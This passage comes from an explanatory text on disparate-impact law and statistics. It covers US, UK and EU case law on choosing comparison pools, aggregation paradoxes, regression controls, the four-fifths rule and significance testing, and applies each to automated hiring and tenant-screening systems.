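The trial judge had compared Hazelwood's teachers with its pupils, which made the district's record look better than it was. The Supreme Court called this a basic misunderstanding and said the comparison should be with qualified public school teachers in the relevant labour market. The parties disagreed about where that market ended. Hazelwood wanted to leave out the city of St. Louis because the city's own schools were trying to keep their teaching staff 50% Black. Without the city, the justices thought the gap between Hazelwood's 3.7% and the market's 5.7% might be small enough to weaken the government's case. With the city included, the market figure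 rose to 15.4%, and that gap might be large enough to strengthen the case.

The Supreme Court sent the question back to the trial judge, who had to find out whether the city's policy was already in force in 1970, when census takers collected the figures. The judge also had to determine how far the policy had changed the city's staff, whether it had drawn away teachers who would otherwise have applied to Hazelwood, whether Black teachers in the city would have preferred to work in the suburbs, and what had happened in other suburban districts. The right figure might fall between the one that included the city and the one that excluded it.

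Justice Stevens, dissenting, saw no need for another trial. A third of Hazelwood's recent recruits had lived in the city when it hired them, and the district had offered no evidence about pay or commuting to suggest that it could not recruit city teachers. He assumed that fair hiring would have produced 30 or 40 Black teachers, a figure between the two estimates. The district had hired 15. His method is rough but sensible for a claimant who cannot prove exactly where a labour market ends. She can calculate the disparity for every plausible boundary, and if it stays large throughout, the exact boundary matters much less.

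The comparison relied on census data because good applicant data were missing. Hazelwood had received 2,373 applications for 282 vacancies in one of the two years, but the parties disagreed about whether the records showed how many applicants were Black. The majority said that such data, if reliable, would be very relevant. Justice White (1977), in an opinion covering both *Hazelwood* and *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, complained that his colleagues had relatively neglected the applicant pool. Online recruitment systems make the applicant comparison he preferred easier because they log every application, but they often lack the applicant's race, so someone must estimate it.

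### Who counts as qualified

In *Wards Cove* (1989), workers at Alaskan salmon canneries compared the large nonwhite share of cannery-line jobs with the small nonwhite share of skilled and office jobs. The Supreme Court rejected this comparison because most cannery workers had not sought the other jobs, many could not have done them, and the comparison left out many qualified people who had never worked on a cannery line. It held that the people in the disputed jobs should be compared with the qualified population in the relevant labour market. Courts still follow this part of the ruling.

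The majority had a good practical argument. If courts compared the racial makeup of the skilled jobs with that of the cannery line, a company could improve its figures by hiring more white workers on the line, without hiring any more nonwhite applicants for skilled jobs.

The requirement is harder to meet for claimants who have not yet seen the employer's data. NTT Data, an IT company, offered jobs to George Mandala and Charles Barnett, two Black technology workers, then withdrew the offers after finding that they had felony convictions. They sued over the company's policy on convictions, citing national statistics showing that Black Americans are arrested and imprisoned at higher rates than white Americans. Writing for a divided federal appeals court in New York, Judge Sullivan (2020) upheld the dismissal of their complaint in *Mandala v. NTT Data, Inc*. The jobs required educational and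 technical credentials, and a disparity in the whole population might not exist among people who hold them. National figures would be enough only if there was reason to think they reflected the qualified pool.

The reasoning is sound to a point, because conviction rates among people with computing degrees may well differ less by race than rates in the whole country. But the plaintiffs could hardly have known the rate among NTT's qualified applicants without the company's records, and they lost before NTT had to hand those over. Sullivan acknowledged that such figures are often unavailable at that stage and that courts often accept substitutes. Judge Chin dissented, and the full court later declined to rehear the case.

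"Qualified" also can't mean "able to satisfy the rule in dispute". If the justices in *Griggs* had compared only workers with a high school diploma, the figures would not have shown the effect of Duke Power's diploma rule. The same problem arises if a vendor compares only applicants its model has already rated suitable. An analyst can safely limit a pool of nurses to those who hold the licence the law requires of every nurse, but not to those who meet a contested score.

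### When a rule keeps people from applying

Applicant records leave out people who don't apply because they know they would fail a requirement. Dianne Rawlinson, a graduate who had specialised in correctional psychology, applied to be a prison guard in Alabama. The state required guards to weigh at least 120 pounds and be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall, and it rejected her because she weighed too little.

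The plaintiff in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) challenged Alabama's height and weight requirements without figures on actual applicants. She used national data instead, which showed that the two requirements together would exclude 41.13% of women and less than 1% of men. The pass rates would be 58.87% for women and 99.76% for men, an impact ratio of 0.59. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this as a prima facie case. Applicant data may hide the effect of such a rule, because women who know they don't meet it may not apply. There was also no reason to think that Alabamians differed much in build from other Americans.

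The Court noticed an error in the figures. The weight rule alone excluded 2.35% of men, so the combined rules must have excluded at least that share. The true figure was between 2.35% and 3.63%, which would raise the ratio only to about 0.60 or 0.61. Alabama did not offer better data, though it could have.

Justice White disagreed because he doubted that women who seriously wanted to be prison guards would resemble women in general, and he wanted evidence that the rule had deterred people from applying. The EEOC nevertheless adopted the majority's view and warns in its manual for investigators that applicant figures may be unsuitable in height and weight cases.

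*Dothard* fits an automated system well when the employer publishes the criterion, for example by stating on a form that it will not consider anyone with a gap in employment. It fits a secret score less well, because people cannot rule themselves out on a ground they do not know about. The actual applicants are therefore usually a sounder pool for such a score than they were for Alabama's rule, unless an earlier step has already reduced the group's numbers, such as software that shows the job advertisement mostly to men.

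### Whether arrest statistics can stand in for renters

The most direct test of population figures as evidence against an automated screening product came in a Connecticut lawsuit. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who had a serious brain injury, to move in with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, turned him down after CrimSAFE, a screening tool sold by CoreLogic, reported a criminal record. The record was a pending shoplifting charge, which Pennsylvania later withdrew. Arroyo and a fair housing organisation sued CoreLogic, arguing that screening for criminal records had a disparate impact on Latino and Black renters.

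Nobody had complete data on the rental applicants' race. Landlords did not send it to CoreLogic, and CoreLogic had no race or ethnicity for about 19% of the Connecticut applicants it had matched to a criminal record. The plaintiffs therefore relied on national and state statistics, which showed higher arrest and incarceration rates for Black and Latino people at every income level.

In *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2020), the federal trial court listed at least three situations in which population figures may serve as evidence: when nothing suggests that the local population differs from the wider one, as in *Dothard*; when the rule may have discouraged people from applying; and when data on actual applicants do not exist. The court added that defendants cannot protect themselves by failing to record race.

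CoreLogic replied that Connecticut's towns differ greatly in racial makeup, with Hartford's population 38% Black and Willimantic's 7%. The court considered this irrelevant, because a town with few Black residents may still arrest them at several times the white rate. Evidence that the gap in arrest rates was smaller among the people who rent from CoreLogic's clients would have helped the company. The court also distinguished housing from skilled work, because eligibility for a flat depends largely on income and location. The plaintiffs had accounted for both. The court drew support from *Reyes*, the trailer park case, where the tenants had alleged that 36.4% of Virginia's Latinos and 3.6% of its other residents were undocumented.

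The court did not accept the statistics as proof. It left for trial the disputed question of whether they reflected the real pool of renters, and the trial never settled it. In 2023 the judge decided that the Fair Housing Act did not cover CoreLogic's role. The Second Circuit upheld that result in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (20 February 2026), but on the ground that CoreLogic had not caused the denial, because the landlord had chosen the criteria and made the decision. The appeals judges also held that the housing organisation had no standing to sue, which removed the claim on behalf of Black renters. They did not rule on the arrest statistics. Other courts may still adopt the 2020 reasoning, but no appellate court has approved it.

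One weakness of the plaintiffs' proxy is that general arrest statistics include many people whom WinnResidential's settings would have ignored because the offence was too old or of the wrong type. According to the trial findings in the *Arroyo Decision* (2023), those settings matched disqualifying records in 762 searches in 2018, or 2.2% of the landlord's applicants. A closer proxy would count only the records that the landlord had told the software to look for.

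### The pool in UK and EU law

In British law, identifying the practice at issue usually also identifies the pool of people to compare. Lady Hale explained in *Essop* that the comparison should in general cover everyone the practice affects, for better or worse, and no one else. The practice in that case was a Home Office promotion exam, so the pool was the people who had to take it.

The choice of pool mattered more in the linked case of Mr Naeem, a Muslim chaplain who challenged the Prison Service's pay scale. If the tribunal had compared only chaplains who joined since 2002, when salaried posts opened to Muslims, the disadvantage would largely have disappeared. The Supreme Court refused to narrow the pool because the pay scale applied to every chaplain, including the Christians who had served for decades.

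Claimants can't narrow the pool to suit their case. In *Jones v University of Manchester* (1993), a woman challenged an age limit for a careers adviser's post and wanted to compare only people who had graduated as mature students. The Court of Appeal held that the pool was all graduates with the relevant experience. In *Dobson v North Cumbria Integrated Care NHS Foundation Trust* (2021), the tribunal itself drew the pool too narrowly. A community nurse with caring responsibilities objected to a new requirement to work some weekends, and the tribunal looked only at her own small team, who were nearly all women and could meet the requirement. The appeal tribunal held that the pool was all the trust's community nurses, since the requirement applied to all of them.

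For hiring software, the British approach suggests comparing everyone the system scored. The Equality Act also requires that there be no material difference between the circumstances of the cases compared. An employer could therefore argue that people without an essential qualification don't belong in the pool, which would resemble the American argument.

The EU's Court of Justice has given guidance on choosing comparison groups but has not set a formula. In *Royal Copenhagen* (1995), an equal pay case from a Danish ceramics factory, it said that each group must include all the workers in a comparable situation, and that the groups must be fairly large and their makeup must not be arbitrary. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), which concerned a British rule requiring two years' service before an employee could claim unfair dismissal, it said the best approach was to compare the proportion of men who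 could satisfy the rule with the proportion of women who could.

National courts have applied such guidance unevenly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell found in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that European judges decide the make-up of the groups case by case, often by intuition, and seldom use statistics. The paper describes this flexibility as a deliberate strength of EU law, but warns that it lets designers of automated systems pick whichever measure makes their systems look best.

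### How adding jobs together misleads

Even an undisputed pool can give the wrong answer if it mixes decisions that different people made about different jobs. Suppose an employer fills two jobs:

| | Men hired | Women hired | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Job Y | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 42 of 100 (42%) | 18 of 100 (18%) | 0.43 |

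Men and women have the same selection rate within each job, but the combined ratio is 0.43 solely because most women applied for the job where nearly all applicants were rejected. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The best-known real example is from the University of California, Berkeley, whose graduate schools admitted about 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants in 1973. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell showed in 1975 that most of the difference came from women applying to departments that were harder to get into.

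Aggregation can also hide discrimination. Take two other jobs, in both of which women do worse:

| | Men hired | Women hired | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job P | 12 of 20 (60%) | 36 of 80 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Job Q | 24 of 80 (30%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0.33 |
| Both jobs | 36 of 100 (36%) | 38 of 100 (38%) | 1.06 |

An employer that published only the bottom row could claim that women had a slight advantage.

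A vendor such as Workday has the same difficulty on a far larger scale, with thousands of employers instead of two jobs. In *Mobley*, Judge Lin relied on the net effect across all units but left open how to calculate it. Pooling all applications would be a poor method, because older applicants may apply to more selective employers.

A better method compares people who competed for the same opening and then adds up the results. In job P, the employer hired 48 of 100 applicants, so at equal rates it would have hired 38.4 of the 80 women. It hired 36, a shortfall of 2.4. In job Q, it would have hired 5.2 women at equal rates but hired 2, a shortfall of 3.2. The total shortfall is 5.6 women, although women were ahead in the crude total. By the same calculation, the shortfall for jobs X and Y is zero. American courts have long accepted a version of this method, the Mantel-Haenszel test, which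 also checks whether chance could explain the total.

If the women themselves chose to apply for job Y, the vendor is not responsible for the 0.43. But if the vendor's software recommended job Y to women and job X to men, the crude total matters, because comparing women and men within each job would hide the harm the software did. The practice would then be the recommendation, and the reference population would be everyone who received one.

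### Controls, and what they can hide

Comparing people within the same job is a simple form of control, meaning that the analyst holds some factor constant to see whether a gap remains. Regression does this for several factors at once. A regression of pay might take the form:

salary = a + b × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man) + c × years of experience + d × level of education

The analyst finds the values of a, b, c and d that best fit the payroll. If b is −$2,000, women earn on average $2,000 less than men with the same experience and education.

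Defendants can almost always name a factor that the regression left out. The Supreme Court dealt with this objection in *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986). North Carolina's agricultural extension service had kept separate branches for Black and white staff until 1965 and had paid the Black staff less. The plaintiffs' regression, which controlled for education, length of service and job title, showed that Black employees earned $331 a year less than comparable white employees in 1974 and $395 less in 1975. The appeals court rejected the analysis because it did not include every measurable influence on pay. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a missing variable normally affects how much weight a regression deserves, not whether a court may consider it, although some regressions are too incomplete to be of any use. The justices also noted that the service had listed possible explanations without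 trying to show that any of them removed the gap.

*Bazemore* helps claimants answer the objection that their regression needs another control. But some controls can hide discrimination because they are themselves affected by it. Suppose a firm has 100 men and 100 equally able women. It has promoted 60 of the men and 30 of the women to senior posts, which pay $60,000, and everyone else earns $40,000. Men average $52,000 and women $46,000. A regression that controls for whether someone holds a senior post will show no gap, since men and women at the same level earn the same. If the firm's promotions were biased, the control has hidden their effect on pay. The job titles in *Bazemore* could have caused the same problem, and performance ratings and previous salary are other common concerns.

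An expert can make a scoring model's disparity disappear from a regression by controlling for every input. If sex is not an input, applicants with identical inputs receive identical scores, so the regression must find no effect of sex. This proves that the model does not use sex directly, which is useful evidence against disparate treatment but not against disparate impact. In the earlier example, the question that removed people with employment gaps treated men and women with the same gap equally, yet it still excluded a larger share of women.

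For a disparate-impact claim, it makes sense to measure the disparity without controlling for the challenged inputs. The employer can explain why those inputs matter for the job at the next stage, where it bears the burden of proof. Letting the employer introduce them as controls would shift that burden to the claimant. Controlling for things outside the challenged practice, such as which vacancy a person applied for, does not shift the burden.

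### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues want European courts to have a standard starting point for such comparisons, and they propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity. It starts from the make-up of the winners and losers. Demographic disparity (DD) exists when a group forms a larger share of the people who were rejected than of the people who were accepted:

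DD = group's share of the rejected − group's share of the accepted

The conditional version makes the same comparison within strata, which are sets of people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as the job they applied for. Amazon, which built the measure into its SageMaker Clarify testing tool, combines the strata into one number by weighting each according to its size:

CDD = Σ (nᵢ ÷ N) × DDᵢ

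Here nᵢ is the number of people in stratum i, N is the total number of people, and Σ means adding up the results for all strata.

In jobs X and Y together, women are 82 of the 140 rejected applicants (58.6%) and 18 of the 60 accepted (30%), so DD is 28.6 percentage points. Within each job, women's share of the rejected equals their share of the accepted, so CDD is correctly zero. In jobs P and Q, the disparity appears only within each job. Women are 49.2% of the rejected and 51.4% of the accepted overall, so DD is about −2 points and shows no disparity against them. But DD is 9.6 points within job P and 16.6 within job Q, which gives a CDD of 13.1 and correctly shows the disparity.

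Wachter and colleagues propose this measure as baseline evidence that every court, regulator and developer would calculate in the same way, leaving judges to decide whether a given disparity is unlawful. They argue that such evidence is particularly necessary for algorithms because people can't rely on intuition to notice that a system has disadvantaged them.

But somebody still has to choose the strata, which reopens the dispute about tainted controls. An employer that may condition on seniority can remove the effect of biased promotions from CDD as easily as from a regression. Averaging can also hide disparities, since a 15-point disparity against women in one job cancels a 15-point disparity in their favour in another job of the same size. Analysts should therefore report the results for each stratum alongside the average.

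The measure also depends heavily on the group's size. Suppose a system accepts 490 of 980 majority applicants (50%) and 2 of 20 minority applicants (10%). The impact ratio is very low, at 0.20, but DD is only about 3 percentage points because the minority makes up 0.4% of accepted applicants and 3.5% of rejected ones. A regulator that set a single threshold for DD would miss severe discrimination against small minorities. Anyone using DD should report selection rates alongside it.

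### Dividing the over-forties

Age raises a further question about whom to compare, because the US statute protects everyone aged 40 or over. Suppose a company with 300 employees makes some of them redundant:

| Age | Employees | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 100 | 12 (12%) |
| 40 to 49 | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| 50 and over | 100 | 20 (20%) |

If the court compares everyone aged 40 and over with everyone younger, the rates are 12.5% and 12%, and there is no case. If it compares people aged 50 and over with everyone under 50, the rates are 20% and 8.5%.

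In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states allowed former employees in their fifties to compare themselves with younger colleagues, including those in their forties. The employees claimed that a round of redundancies had hit them harder. The judges reasoned that the statute forbids discrimination because of age, not because of membership in the group over 40. They also relied on *Teal*, the case about Connecticut's written test, because treating workers in their forties well does not help a dismissed worker of 55.

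Three other federal appeals courts had ruled the opposite way. They worried that each plaintiff could set a cut-off just below his own age and search until he found a disparity. An employer might then face a claim from workers over fifty and, after correcting that disparity, another from workers over sixty. Someone who tries enough cut-offs will eventually find a gap produced by chance, but stricter statistical tests are a better response to that risk than ignoring a gap as clear as the one in the table.

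British law avoids the dispute because the Equality Act lets an age group be any range of ages. The claimants in *Essop*, for example, compared people aged 35 and over with younger candidates. The American disagreement could matter for hiring software, since a model that penalises long careers may harm applicants aged 62 much more than those aged 42. Figures for everyone over 40 would then understate the effect on the oldest applicants.

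### A share of the applicants, or a share of the past

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a dispute over reference populations in a different kind of case, *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, which concerns admissions to four selective middle schools in Maryland. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), the school district began considering poverty levels at applicants' schools. The share of Asian American pupils, who were concentrated in wealthier schools, then fell. A later version of the policy admits pupils by lottery, but those from wealthier schools need higher test scores to enter the lottery.

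A group of parents alleges that the district designed the policy to reduce the number of Asian American pupils. This is a constitutional claim about intent. Under Title VII, by contrast, a plaintiff could argue that an unjustified disparity is unlawful in itself.

The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils still made up a larger share of those admitted than of applicants. The appeals court in *Coalition for TJ*, an earlier case about a Virginia high school, had used the same benchmark. Asian American applicants' share of offers at that school fell from about 73% to 54% after a change of policy, but it was still higher than their share of the applicant pool, which was about 49%.

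The Supreme Court will decide whether the plaintiffs must show an "aggregate disparate impact relative to its share of the applicant pool", according to the question quoted by Somin (2026) in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*. Somin thinks the appeals court's approach is badly wrong, and discloses that his wife represented the plaintiffs in the Virginia case. The Maryland parents argue that a government could set racial targets, meet them and escape inquiry into its motives. The district calls its policy a colour-blind lottery.

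The parents have a strong point about intent. An official who sets out to cut a group's admissions from 73% to 54% has acted against that group, even if 54% exceeds its share of applicants. The applicant benchmark is better where motive is irrelevant, because a fall from an earlier level does not show that the earlier level was fair. If the old test favoured one group for no good reason, replacing it will reduce that group's share, and a comparison with the past would make that correction look like a harm.

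A ruling for the parents would therefore not have to change the comparison in statutory disparate-impact cases, but it might still influence those cases. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the case could have implications for employment law.

### Whether a comparison is needed at all

Black homeowners in New York sued Emigrant Mortgage over refinancing loans whose interest rate could jump to 18% after a missed payment, and a jury found the lender liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. The Second Circuit upheld the verdict 2–1 in 2025. The lender then asked the Supreme Court to review the case, arguing in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) that the appeals courts were now divided on the questions it raised.

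One of those questions was whether a practice must hurt the protected group more than others. According to the law firm Orrick's *Mortgage lender files writ of cert. with SCOTUS* (2025), Emigrant argued that the ruling allowed liability for an "adverse" impact without any disproportionate effect. The disputed wording was "adverse or disproportionate", and the "or" seems to make the comparison optional. The same appeals court had used similar wording in earlier housing cases. But in a case about a Connecticut fire department, it had also held that plaintiffs must identify people affected by a policy and compare them with similarly situated people who are not.

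Emigrant's reading of the law is more convincing here. Consumer law may forbid a loan that ruins Black and white borrowers at the same rate, but such a loan does not disadvantage one group relative to the other. However, a lender may market a harmful product almost entirely in Black neighbourhoods, leaving few white borrowers to compare. The answer is to choose a wider reference population, such as all homeowners in the city who might have refinanced, and compare the share of each group that ended up with the loan.

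On 12 January 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026). That left the verdict against Emigrant in place, but a refusal to hear a case is not an endorsement of the lower court's reasoning.

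## How large the difference must be, and whether it could be chance

Once a court has decided which practice and reference population to examine, the impact ratio is easy to calculate. Lawyers often confuse the two remaining questions, which are whether the difference is large enough to matter and whether it could be due to chance. An employer that interviews three of five men and two of five women has a ratio of 0.67, which looks serious, but interviewing one more woman would make the rates equal. A vendor that has screened millions of people can be nearly certain that a difference is not due to chance, even if it is too small for any applicant to notice.

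### The four-fifths rule

US agencies judge the size of a difference in selection rates by the four-fifths rule. They "generally" regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and generally don't if it is more. The rule comes from *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the EEOC issued jointly with the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice. The federal government now plans to rescind the guidelines.

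Under the EEOC (1978) guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has produced an unusual pool of applicants. For example, an employer that advertises widely among women with little experience may lower women's selection rate without treating any applicant worse.

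When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at results from a longer period or from other places that use the same procedure in the same way. If an employer has not kept the records it should have and a group is underrepresented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the failure to keep records.

The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but not age or disability, so they don't govern the age claims against Workday. Enforcement policy can also differ from the law. If the whole selection process has no adverse impact, the agencies normally don't act against its individual steps, but the Connecticut employees in *Teal* won the right to challenge one step of such a process four years after the Guidelines were issued.

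The four-fifths rule is not the legal definition of disparate impact. Congress gave the EEOC no power to make binding rules under Title VII, so judges follow the Guidelines only as far as they find them persuasive. The agencies explained in 1979 that they had not intended the rule as a legal definition, and the Supreme Court described it in 1988 as no more than a rule of thumb. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) criticizes machine-learning researchers for giving the rule far too much weight. Adjusting a model until its ratio reaches 0.81 makes an agency investigation less likely, but a claimant can still sue.

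### Counting passes or counting failures

Suppose 98% of men and 95% of women pass an automated identity check. The ratio of pass rates is 0.97, well above the four-fifths threshold. But women are 2.5 times as likely as men to fail (5% versus 2%). The same check can therefore look harmless when pass rates are compared and alarming when failure rates are compared.

*Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a ruling by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, uses an imaginary police department to show how the four-fifths rule can produce odd results. The department has 500 Black and 1,200 white officers, and a new policy leads it to dismiss 90 Black officers and no white ones. The policy satisfies the rule because 82% of the Black officers keep their jobs, compared with 100% of the white officers. But if the department gives a raise to 12 white officers (1%) and 3 Black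 officers (0.6%), the ratio is 0.6 and the raises break the rule, although they affect far fewer people than the dismissals, and much less severely.

Switching to dismissal rates does not solve the problem. If the department dismissed one Black officer and nobody else, the ratio of Black to white dismissal rates would be infinite. When an outcome is rare, ratios of failure rates exaggerate small differences and ratios of pass rates hide large ones. An expert should report both ratios, along with the number of people affected. For a fraud flag or an eviction screen, where most people pass and a failure does serious harm, the failure rates are usually more useful to a court.

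### The European test has no number

In *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice had to decide how large a difference must be to show disparate impact. Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez lost their jobs in 1991 after about 15 months. They could not claim compensation for unfair dismissal because Britain required two years of employment. When the government extended this rule to all employers in 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women qualified.

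The women argued that any more than a minimal difference was enough if there were reliable figures for the entire workforce. The UK government wanted to require a markedly different impact, and the European Commission proposed a test of statistical significance. The judges adopted none of these tests. They asked whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men could satisfy the rule, and thought the 1985 figures, on their face, did not show this.

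They added that a smaller gap might also point to discrimination if it was "persistent and relatively constant" for many years. They left the British courts to apply this to the later figures, some of which appear below.

| Year | Men who qualified | Women who qualified | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 77.4% | 68.9% | 8.5 | 0.89 |
| 1989 | 72.0% | 63.8% | 8.2 | 0.89 |
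| 1991 | 74.5% | 67.4% | 7.1 | 0.90 |
| 1993 | 78.4% | 74.1% | 4.3 | 0.95 |

In *Regina v. Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Seymour Smith* (2000), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, split three to two over these numbers. Lord Nicholls, for the majority, called them "borderline country" but could not dismiss a gap that had lasted seven years across the whole national workforce. Lord Slynn replied that a gap must be significant even if it lasts. He found it odd that a rule could be lawful in 1985 and discriminatory in 1991, even though the women's position had improved slightly by then. The women lost anyway, because the majority accepted the government's justification that a longer qualifying period might encourage employers to recruit.

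The disagreement shows how unpredictable a test without a numerical threshold can be. The trial-level judges and the Court of Appeal had used the same figures, but only the Court of Appeal had found a considerable difference. Comparing failure rates would have made the gap look larger here too, since 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men did not qualify in 1985, a ratio of 1.38. Lord Nicholls left open whether courts should use failure rates.

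The women's case would have failed at once under a four-fifths rule, since their ratio never fell below 0.88. The European approach gives some weight to how long a gap persists, which suits a scoring system that produces the same modest gap every month. Lord Nicholls also said that the greater the disparity, the more diligently a government must monitor whether its rule is working. The later directives, which test for "particular disadvantage", also set no numerical threshold.

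### How much difference luck can make

A fair selection process rarely passes exactly the same share of two groups. This is true even of a model that always gives the same applicant the same score, because chance affects who applies. The two-proportion z-test is the usual way to check whether chance could explain a gap.

The test starts by supposing that both groups have the same chance, p, of selection. Count each selection as 1 and each rejection as 0. The variance of a single result, a measure of how much it fluctuates, is then p(1 − p). A selection rate is the average of n such results, so luck partly cancels out and the variance falls to p(1 − p) ÷ n. When an analyst subtracts one group's rate from the other's, the fluctuations of both affect the answer, so their variances add up:

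variance of the gap = p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of a gap that luck alone would produce. Nobody knows p, so the analyst estimates it from the selection rate of both groups together. Dividing the actual gap by the standard error gives z:

z = (rate₁ − rate₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Suppose a model passes 150 of 500 men (30%) and 110 of 500 women (22%). It passes 260 of the 1,000 people overall, so the overall pass rate, p, is 0.26. The standard error of the gap is √(0.26 × 0.74 × 0.004) = 0.0277, or 2.8 percentage points. The gap is 8 points, so z is 0.08 ÷ 0.0277 = 2.9, which means the gap is nearly three times what chance would typically produce.

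If the groups had equal prospects, z would follow a bell curve in large samples and fall above 1.96 or below -1.96 only 5% of the time. The p-value (not the p in the formula) is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if prospects were equal. Most statisticians call a result significant if the p-value is below 5%.

The same formula gives very different answers for groups of different sizes:

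| Selection rates | People in each group | Impact ratio | z | p-value | Plausible range for the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 22% | 50 | 0.73 | 0.9 | 36% | −9 to 25 points |
| 30% and 22% | 500 | 0.73 | 2.9 | 0.4% | 3 to 13 points |
| 30% and 29.5% | 100,000 | 0.98 | 2.4 | 1.4% | 0.1 to 0.9 points |

The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of gaps that fit the data reasonably well. It is often more useful to a judge than the p-value because it shows both how large the gap might be and whether it could be due to chance. With 50 people in each group, the true gap could be very large or could favour women. With 100,000 in each group, there is almost certainly a gap of less than one percentage point.

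The second row is the easy case because the ratio is below four-fifths, chance is an unlikely explanation, and 40 more women would have passed at the men's rate. A US court should accept these figures as sufficient for the statistical part of a prima facie case. A European court would probably find the women's pass rate of 22% "considerably smaller" than the men's 30%.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups had equal prospects, not the probability that chance caused the gap. The federal appeals court in Chicago confused the two in 2000, when it wrote that two standard deviations meant "less than a 5% probability" that the disparity was due to chance. The difference matters when someone tests many systems. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hiring tools are biased, and a test that flags any tool with a p-value below 5% catches 40 of them. The test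 will also flag about 48 of the 950 fair tools, so more than half of the tools it flags will be fair.

### Two or three standard deviations

US judges usually describe these results in standard deviations, by which they mean the standard error in the formula. The practice goes back to *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a Supreme Court case about grand juries in a Texas county. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned over 11 years. A random draw would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12. The actual number was 29 standard deviations below that. The justices wrote in a footnote that a difference greater than "two or three standard deviations" would generally make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random, and they applied the same test later that year in *Hazelwood*.

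The phrase "two or three standard deviations" is imprecise. Two standard deviations correspond to a p-value of about 4.6% and three to about 0.3%, so the stricter reading requires a result about 17 times less likely to arise by chance. The choice made no difference in a case with a gap of 29 standard deviations. The First Circuit pointed out that any number greater than two or three is greater than two, and reported that most federal courts have settled on 1.96.

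That threshold assumes a two-tailed test, which counts gaps in either direction. A one-tailed test counts only gaps against the claimant's group, which lowers the threshold to a z of 1.64. An expert who gets a z of 1.8 can therefore make the result significant or not by choosing the test, so experts should have to choose before seeing the data.

European courts have not adopted such a threshold. In *Enderby*, the equal pay case, the Court of Justice told national courts to check for small samples, chance and short-term effects, but gave them no numbers to apply. A z-test can help assess whether a difference arose by chance, and several years of data can rule out a short-term effect, but a European judge may decide both points without calculation. The test results in *Essop* had a 0.1% likelihood of arising by chance, which would have met any of these standards.

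### What small samples can prove

The z-test relies on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation when the numbers are small. A common rule of thumb is to avoid the test if, assuming both groups had the same chance of selection, either group would be expected to have fewer than five selections or fewer than five rejections.

Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting the possible selections. Suppose an employer chooses 7 people from 10 men and 10 women, and picks 6 men and 1 woman. There are 77,520 ways to choose 7 people from 20. Of these, 120 include no women and 2,100 include exactly one. If every combination were equally likely, the employer would pick one woman or none 2,220 times in 77,520, or 2.9% of the time. Including results equally lopsided against men doubles this to 5.7%.

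The z-test for the same numbers gives a z-score of 2.3 and a p-value of 1.9%. One expert could therefore tell the court that the result is significant, and another that it isn't. The second expert would be using the better method, but a judge should hesitate to decide the case solely on the difference between 5.7% and 5%.

Finding no significant difference in a small sample does not prove that the process is fair. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. If a model truly passes 30% of men and 22% of women, a z-test with 50 people in each group will detect the gap only about 15% of the time. With 500 in each group, it will do so about 82% of the time. If an employer with 100 applicants reports "no significant disparity", that is very weak evidence that its process is fair, and a court should ask how large a gap the test could have detected.

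In the first row of the earlier table, the ratio of 0.73 should not be enough by itself for a prima facie case, but the p-value of 36% should not clear the employer either, so the sensible response is to look for more data. In *Fudge v. City of Providence* (1985), the First Circuit refused to let a claimant rely on the four-fifths rule when the sample was too small to rule out chance.

Pooling similar decisions is often the best way to get a large enough sample. Suppose an employer uses the same model to fill ten similar vacancies. For each vacancy, 50 men and 50 women apply, and 30% of the men and 22% of the women pass. The difference for any single vacancy is far from significant (z = 0.9), but the difference for all ten together is significant (z = 2.9). The First Circuit compared the effect of a larger sample to tossing a coin. Getting three or more tails in four tosses is common (31%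 of the time), while getting 30 or more in 40 is very rare (about 0.1%).

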